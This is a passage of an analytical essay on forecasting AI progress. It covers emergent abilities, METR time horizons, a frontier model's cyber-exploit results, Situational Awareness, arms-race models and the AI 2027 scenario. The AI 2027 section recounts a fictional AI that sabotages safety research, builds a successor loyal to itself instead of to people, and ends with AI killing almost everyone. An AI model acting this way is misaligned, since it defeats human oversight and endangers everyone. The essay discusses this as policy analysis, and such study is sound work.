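In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. A model may improve steadily at each step of a task while its score leaps, because many tests give credit only for a perfect answer. If each of *L* steps is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then

chance that the whole answer is right = *p* to the power *L*

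For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Steps right on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The number of correct steps nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but the chance of a perfect answer rises about 600-fold.

The same formula removes the jump in three-digit addition. If a sum counts as correct only when all three digits are right, models that scored 1%, 8% and 80% would have got 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. The score for whole sums rose by about six points per doubling of model size at first and by 19 points later, which looks like an acceleration, but accuracy on single digits rose by 19 points per doubling at first and by 13 later. The calculation is rough, since some sums have four digits and errors are not really independent,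 as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability result from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of as simply right or wrong, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so a short test can miss a weak ability.

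*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The paper also produced apparent emergent abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models more harshly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in their original paper that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring hides progress too, because a model gets no credit for becoming more confident in the right option until it ranks that option above all the others. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit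 for this confidence, the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

The critique was itself exaggerated when it reached policymakers. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the critique had "debunked" the original paper. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if human-level AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". His experiments revealed smooth curves beneath jumps that other researchers had already discovered, in tasks as simple as arithmetic, which does not show that we could see human-level AI coming.

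### Why a smooth curve may give no warning

The all-or-nothing result may be the one a regulator cares about, because someone who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a power station has not broken in. CSET similarly observes that a model that can almost do a task is hardly more useful than one that cannot do it at all. Smooth underlying progress gives early warning only if somebody measures it and knows what level is dangerous.

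Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, and a regulator wants a safeguard in place before AI can complete the whole task half the time. AI will reach that point when each step succeeds about 93% of the time. If that figure is 60% today and rises by ten percentage points a year, the regulator has 40 months. But the success rate for the whole task would be 0.6% now, 3% after one year and 11% after two. If the regulator tracks only the whole task and waits until it succeeds one time in ten, about 16 months will remain, which is too short for the 18-month safeguard in the earlier example. Measuring the success rate of each step would let the regulator see the progress earlier and start on the safeguard today.

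Real tasks seldom come with a list of steps to score. CSET cites an experiment by RAND in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The models did not seem to help. Perhaps an easily measured score could have predicted how large a model would have to be to help, but there is no obvious candidate. It also took almost a year after GPT-4's public release to design and run such trials.

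### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Some jumps still appear when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on two large sets of exam questions, using scores that reward a model for confidence in the right answer. Performance still improved sharply once the models' pretraining loss, the measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, though it is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. The critics have therefore explained many of the reported jumps but not all, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

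Developers can predict a larger model's loss fairly well before they train it, so if they knew the threshold in loss at which an ability appears, they could estimate which model will cross it. But so far researchers have located thresholds by looking at models that had already crossed them. Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty. They could see from their finer measure that small models were improving, but they could not tell from it at what size the test score would rise sharply.

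Human forecasters have a mixed record. In 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting competition in which researchers badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for the following year were much better. Both rounds used existing benchmarks, so neither tested whether people can foresee an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

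Abilities can also improve without a larger model. Users discovered after training was over that telling a language model to think step by step made it much better at mathematics. Anderljung and colleagues list other ways to improve a model after training, such as giving it a calculator or a search engine. A forecast based on model size will miss these improvements, and so will a safety test that nobody repeats after release.

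### A change in the time-horizon trend

By 2026, much of the argument had shifted from model size to dates. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Modest gains in reliability can look dramatic on this measure because the risk of failure compounds over many steps. If each step has a 1% risk of failure, a system has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the risk to 0.5% raises that to 138 steps, which doubles the horizon.

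METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It suspected that growth had sped up in 2024 but had data on only six models. At the start of 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. After two years at that pace, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been under the old trend. By the formula for a discontinuity, that puts AI two years ahead of the earlier trend, even though no single model made a sudden jump.

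The analysis predicted that progress would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing power. Readers pointed out that the speed-up also depended on the success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lay almost exactly on a straight line through earlier models. If every step carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would always be about three times the 80% horizon. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, so the formula does not hold for real tasks. A trend at one success rate may therefore not appear at another.

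### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, a report on its tests, Anthropic tracked progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. It fitted one straight line to its earlier leading models and another to its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. By this measure, Anthropic's progress had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the second line began.

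The claim of more than eight months of progress in two comes from the top of this range, since two months at 4.3 times the old pace equals 8.6 months. But that estimate starts the second line at Opus 4.6, so the line includes only two models. Using the scores directly gives a smaller figure. Mythos scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which is about six months of progress at the previous rate of nearly 16 points a year for Anthropic's models. After subtracting the two months that passed, the jump is 6.6 months by the first method and about four by the second.

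Anthropic acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, so its score had a wide margin of error, and that the result was sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. The company wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's scores and that the public version converted them to include models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader is right, Mythos was a jump for Anthropic but not for the industry, because Anthropic had been behind.

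A larger model is probably the best explanation for at least part of the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd inferred that it was about five times the size. A company cannot easily repeat such an increase every two months. Anthropic credited human research and said that it had interviewed the staff involved, although it would not publish the details. It rejected the idea that AI had produced the gain by speeding up its researchers. Some of the major discoveries initially attributed to Mythos had turned out to be smaller contributions or the careful execution of a human's plan.

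Tuning to benchmarks could have inflated Anthropic's index, since the company chose the tests and uses many of them in its daily work. Tuning is a weaker explanation for Mythos's skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos around seven months ahead of trend. In a test run by outsiders, Mythos also became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

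The cybersecurity results also show that how sudden progress looks depends on the task. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, Mythos scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, which looks like ordinary progress. The difference was starker when the task was to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded reliably, although Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences for the test. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those bugs. Overall, Mythos could exploit four different bugs, and Opus 4.6 only one. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of these abilities, without needing to settle the argument about the trend.

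The next models did not continue the jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was in line with the earlier trend. In late May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos either. These results are consistent with a single step up in model size, but they are weak evidence about whether the trend has changed, because both models probably belong to a smaller and cheaper class than Mythos.

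### What a briefing should state

A briefing about a jump on a graph should name the measure and explain how it scores partly correct answers. It should say what each axis shows and whether equal distances represent equal amounts or equal multiples. It should also identify the fitted trend, including the dates and companies it covers, and give the number of data points on each side of the supposed break.

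For Mythos in April 2026, such a statement might have read: "On Anthropic's index, plotted against release date on an ordinary scale, Mythos Preview scored about eight points above the company's best model from two months earlier. Anthropic's previous leading models had gained nearly 16 points a year. Mythos Preview is the only model clearly above that trend, its score has a wide margin of error, and it is roughly on trend when other companies' models are included." An official responsible for cybersecurity would need a separate warning that Mythos could reliably turn browser flaws into working attacks, which its predecessor could almost never do.

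## The essay Situational Awareness and the effect of warnings on competition

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a 165-page series of essays on the path from the language models of the time to superintelligence. It makes a dated forecast based on the steady growth of language models, and a recommendation to the US government. Aschenbrenner had belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him that April. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him because he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety document, which the company considered a leak.

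### From trend lines to a race with China

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year. Together they would multiply effective compute, the central quantity in Davidson's model, by about ten each year and by 10,000 in four years. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that work on their own. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another advance of that size would make artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at roughly human level, "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

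Up to this point the forecast is a steep but continuous trend. It becomes abrupt in the second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, when AI takes over AI research. Aschenbrenner calculated that the computers available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, while a leading company employed a few hundred. He assumed that this increase in effort, about a millionfold, would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. Even at that rate, a decade of improvement would arrive within a year, a discontinuity of nine years by the formula given earlier.

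The speed-up is much smaller than the increase in effort mainly because researchers need computers to run experiments. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could use the same computers ten times as effectively by avoiding bugs and choosing better experiments. He also allowed a couple of years for the last tasks that are hardest to automate, which would put the acceleration in 2028 and superintelligence before the end of the decade.

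In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps the most compelling counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if more research effort matters so much, the tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers at universities contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One possible answer is that they lack computers. If so, millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of computers might speed up progress by much less than a factor of ten.

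Aschenbrenner's case for urgency rests on military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he points to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the gap in the Gulf War.

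Aschenbrenner adds that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. The same arithmetic does not support this, since a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years of military progress. His claim depends on what the first superintelligence might be able to do immediately, such as shutting down an opponent's forces by hacking. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone will gain a decisive lead. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a capable rival can catch up by stealing the leader's model. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft, but concluded that American companies must lock down their laboratories.

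His main recommendation was that the United States stay well ahead of China. He argued that it could spend six months on safety in the middle of an intelligence explosion if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He called a safety treaty in a close race "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He proposed offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win.

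The headline forecasts had dates but no probabilities, so a reader could take "strikingly plausible" to mean 20% or 70%. It is too early to call Aschenbrenner's forecast of superintelligence a false alarm, because it extends to the end of the decade.

### Readers in finance and government

The essays quickly reached a general audience. Axios (2024) listed ten takeaways from them that same month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, and cautioned that the work relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

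Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. According to an Aalborg University course that assigns *The Free World Must Prevail*, the fund manages over $1.5 billion. Investors evidently trusted his outlook, although the total doesn't show how many of them came because of the essays. The fund also gives him a financial interest in the growth of AI. Officials who rely on his forecast should know about that interest, although it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

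The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation of the 32 it published on 19 November 2024 was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as surpassing anything China had created.

Aschenbrenner predicted in June that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and five months later the commission asked for one. This sequence alone does not establish that he influenced the commission, which could have got the idea from many other places. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the United States had to be the first mover. He cited the space race and the Apollo programme.

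Technology executives had also promoted the idea of a race with China for years, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay opposing safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. Talk of an AI race was common enough by 2018 that *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) studied its dangers.

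*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project, provides a firmer link. It cites the essays alongside the commission's recommendations and a post by Ivanka Trump. Aschenbrenner probably helped make a government AGI project a familiar idea in Washington, but there is much less reason to think that the commission would have recommended something else without him.

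### Why rivals may hurry

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its rival and wants to spend three months on safety tests. If coming second would do it little harm, it can run the tests and accept being a month behind. But if both companies believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, running the tests could leave it permanently behind. The rival can reason the same way, and so has more to gain by skipping its own tests. A forecast of a sudden jump can have this effect even if the jump never comes, because the companies act on what they expect.

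Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the story of a race as a risk separate from an actual race, though they accept that it also reflects real competition for talent and national ambitions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists some likely harms of a race. A race leaves less time for research on controlling AI and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. It also encourages secrecy, so the public has less chance to debate the dangers.

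The atomic bomb shows how a clearer forecast can change behaviour. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important fission results in open journals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that by 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to predict how long a bomb would take. The government then drastically increased funding, and it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere. War with Germany would have driven the project anyway, but a government could not race to build a bomb until it believed one was within reach.

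### A model with two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this kind of competition into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

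score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

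A higher *µ* makes the race safer, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. Each team chooses the level of safety that serves it best given what the others do, and that choice depends on what the teams know.

Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it wins half the time, so it would also raise its chance of causing a disaster by half a point. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety.

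If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability (*s* = *c* ÷ 2). A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.75 and, if it wins, has a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A rival with a capability of 1.3 can score 1.3 by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader must cut its own safety to 0.2 to match it, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Against a rival with a capability of 0.6, the leader can keep its safety at 0.9.

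| What the teams know | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 1.3 | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 0.6 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 10% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's capability therefore helps when the teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. In this example, the harm is larger than the benefit on average.

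A public warning can change three things in the model. Armstrong and colleagues compare real AI researchers to the teams that know nothing, since people know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. A persuasive forecast like Aschenbrenner's reduces that ignorance. It may also raise *e* by convincing each side that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. In the example, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the average risk from 23% to 42% when both capabilities are known. A warning may also draw in new competitors. With five teams instead of two, the risk when the teams know nothing rises from zero to 60%.

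These percentages illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the result about knowledge depends on an assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck, so that a lead of *d* in score wins with probability

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*))

Here e is about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose a team that is level with its rival gives up a tenth of its safety and so gains a lead of 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 73% if *m* is 10, and to 99% if *m* is 50.

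When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy. In one set of calculations, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous only when *m* was above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think states that expect rapid progress probably also believe small leads are decisive. If so, a forecast like Aschenbrenner's could create the conditions in which information about rivals is most dangerous.

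### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The United States had been through one arms race in which its officials greatly overestimated how fast a rival was moving. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later, US intelligence agencies gave the White House and the military their forecast in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could then have 100 about a year later, and 500 within another year or two.

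The agencies had little evidence. They knew of four launches from the new test range. Two had carried satellites, and the agencies were not sure whether the other two had tested a missile or a satellite launcher. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought the missile's test programme had not even begun. The figure of 500 was also an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build, not what it had decided to build, although the agencies did say it would seek a large force as quickly as possible.

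Soviet leaders encouraged the alarm. Premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. Instead, the Americans sped up. They tested their first ICBM in 1958 and had 40 by 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965.

The true Soviet count in 1961 was four. New evidence led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate sharply that September. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers, while the Air Force's intelligence chief still estimated about 50. The agencies now thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

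Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to the belief that the United States was behind. The dates support this only in part, because the build-up continued after the agencies had corrected their mistake, and more than 950 of the missiles came after that point. Programmes started in response to the scare may have been hard to stop, or the government may have wanted a large force for other reasons.

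The comparison with AI fails in several respects. The CIA was estimating the Soviet missile stockpile, and aerial and satellite photographs eventually settled the question, as the agency's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes. Photographs can't show whether AI will improve abruptly next year, so a mistaken alarm about AI could last longer. The United States also thought it was behind in missiles, whereas Aschenbrenner thought the country was ahead in AI and could stay there. The CIA's estimate was secret, but anyone in Beijing could read *Situational Awareness* the day it appeared.

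An AI race also carries different risks from a missile race. Building too many missiles wastes money and enlarges an arsenal. The main fear in an AI race is that a developer will skip precautions and lose control of its system, which would harm the winner along with everyone else.

### Reasons to warn anyway

Rivals may already know what they would learn from a warning. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", seven years before Aschenbrenner's essays. Aschenbrenner expected dramatic advances, soaring revenue and enormous data centres to alert the Chinese government as well as the American one. In 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

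This reply is only partly convincing. A government may know that AI is important without believing that a lead of a few months could be decisive, and the second belief is the one that makes cutting corners attractive. An author who gives a government a new reason to hurry cannot argue that the warning does little harm because it only repeats what everyone knows.

Silence, on the other hand, leaves regulators unprepared. In the earlier example of an 18-month safeguard against a capability 36 months away, the safeguard would still be ready nine months early if a warning made developers work a third faster. Without a warning, if the regulator starts only when the evidence is public, say in month 24, the safeguard is six months late. A warning would have to triple the pace of development to make the safeguard equally late.

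That calculation assumes that somebody builds the safeguard. If developers respond to the warning and regulators do not, the warning only makes the danger arrive sooner. This is a realistic concern, because the US-China commission's top recommendation was a programme to acquire AGI.

The same warning can also support restraint, depending on which part of it people believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival.

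In a simplified version, two equally matched states value a safe victory at 1, and a state that races while the other pauses is certain to win. Racing is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe. If both pause, each keeps an even chance of winning later. If the loser gets nothing, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each, and neither gains by breaking it if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times the value of victory. If the loser keeps 0.3, the joint pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold drops to about 1.3.

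In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warned that superintelligence could escape control, which is a reason to pause. He also told readers that the loser of the race to build it would be at the winner's mercy, which gives them a reason to race. A warning is therefore less likely to speed up competition if it emphasises the shared danger and doesn't exaggerate the advantage of winning.

Companies face a similar choice, and the fear that a rival will press ahead was also an objection to developers' calls for a slower pace in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of a slowly rising level of safety. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back. At high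 levels holding back remains a stable outcome, but constant racing does not.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because one firm can build a large lead before the other responds. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. When firms can react to each other, openness lets each one check that the other is holding back. Publishing how close the leaders are is therefore most dangerous when their only possible response is to hurry.

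Enforcing restraint between states is a harder problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary of the idea, the United States and China might cooperate because each could threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres.

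Under such a threat, a state that believes a small lead would be decisive has less clear reason to hurry, because pulling ahead would make it a target. But the threat works only if each side detects the other's progress in time, and a sudden jump inside a secret project would leave little chance to do so. Aschenbrenner foresaw the same temptation to disable a rival's computers before it pulled ahead, and considered it a reason to fear war.

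## The AI 2027 scenario and the apparent slowdown of 2025

In April 2025, ten months after *Situational Awareness*, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of AI progress written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, by which time its AI may be slipping out of human control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and written a similar scenario in 2021. His co-authors included Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

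They wrote each period by asking what would happen next, and they restarted the whole story from scratch many times. They also drew on tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems and decide how to respond as events unfold. The AI Futures Project had run more than a dozen of these with hundreds of people. The exercises can show how people might behave in such a crisis, but not how likely it is.

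The story reached people in government. Within two weeks, Kokotajlo and Lifland were explaining it to lawyers and policy specialists on the podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). In May, US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

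### From automated coding to automated research

The scenario opens with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its internal model, Agent-1, to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals the model a month later.

In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computers and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns. Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, follows in September. With 300,000 copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

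A reply to a sceptical essay on the newsletter Interconnects explains those six months. Once AI can do all the coding, people working without its help might need about five years to build an AI that can do all the research. To fit five years into six months, research has to run at ten times its normal speed on average. In the scenario, the speed-up grows from fourfold in March to 25-fold in August, which is roughly enough. If it stayed at fourfold, the same work would take 15 months and Agent-4 would arrive in June 2028. Most of the abruptness therefore comes from each AI helping to build the next.

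The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. In AI 2027, Agent-4's copies amount to 15 million researchers working at human speed, and they accelerate progress about 50-fold. Aschenbrenner imagined the equivalent of 100 million researchers but assumed an acceleration of only tenfold. Agent-4 is better than a human researcher, which explains part of the difference, but there is no evidence yet to show which figure is more accurate.

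The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, a whistleblower has told the press, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using the model. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and by the end of 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down, researchers build a system they can understand, and a small group of people ends up in control of a superintelligence that obeys them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not recommending this second ending.

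### What a dated story adds to a probability

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Planners can use these probabilities to decide how much to spend and when, but officials can't predict from them which meeting will matter or what its participants will know.

AI 2027 describes a British government that, in May 2027, has no idea how capable OpenBrain's model Agent-3 is. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counted only deployment outside the company, and it was using Agent-3 internally. An official who reads this in 2025 can ask for the next agreement to count internal use as deployment, which would be worthwhile even if Agent-3 never existed.

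In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true and that each specific event added to a scenario makes the whole story less likely. He still thinks writing a detailed scenario is worthwhile because it produces definite hypotheses that people can examine, even if a particular one is improbable.

A writer who always picks the most likely next event will also leave out most of the accidents that cause delay. Suppose there are five independent accidents, such as a war over Taiwan or a financial crash, each with a 20% chance of happening. The most likely future contains none of them, but the chance of avoiding all five is only 33%. AI progress in a story written this way will therefore usually be faster than the writer expects it to be in reality.

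Kokotajlo and colleagues expected events to move more slowly than in their scenario. When they began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date, meaning he saw an even chance of the event by then. By publication his median had slipped to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, with about an 80% chance that real events would move more slowly. Kokotajlo likewise called the group highly uncertain in the launch note to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, but few people read launch notes, so his caveat was less visible than the year in the title.

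### Objections to the forecasting model

The most serious technical dispute was about METR's time horizon, which AI 2027 had used to predict when AI would automate coding. In one version of its model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that about four, and all the doublings together take 50 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. That date is the same whether today's AI can handle tasks of 15 seconds or 15 minutes, which is strange because the forecast is supposed to depend on measurements of today's AI.

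A reasonable argument for some acceleration is that a person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so an AI with the same skills should not hit a limit at any particular length. But the data cannot yet show how strong the effect is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that people disagree strongly about it, which leads to vastly different predictions, and that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

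The AI 2027 team also made a mistake at publication by sharing a graph with a time-horizon curve that their model had not produced. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that AI has since progressed at 1.04 times the speed of a central path from the actual model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the faulty curve. In July 2025, Lifland pushed his median for AGI back from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

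Their longer-term answer was to stop relying on one measure. By August 2026 they had added two others, the revenue of AI companies and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The second is simple enough to check by hand. Let *u* be the speed-up today, *U* the speed-up that corresponds to full automation, and *D* the time in which the excess over 1 doubles. Then

time to full automation = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

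Kokotajlo's estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *D* = five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028. If in August 2026 AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR had found in an experiment, full automation would come a year later.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak support for the dates because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. But the formula lets a critic change one number and see how much it affects the result.

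### AI as a normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to what they see as a habit among both utopians and pessimists of treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent entity.

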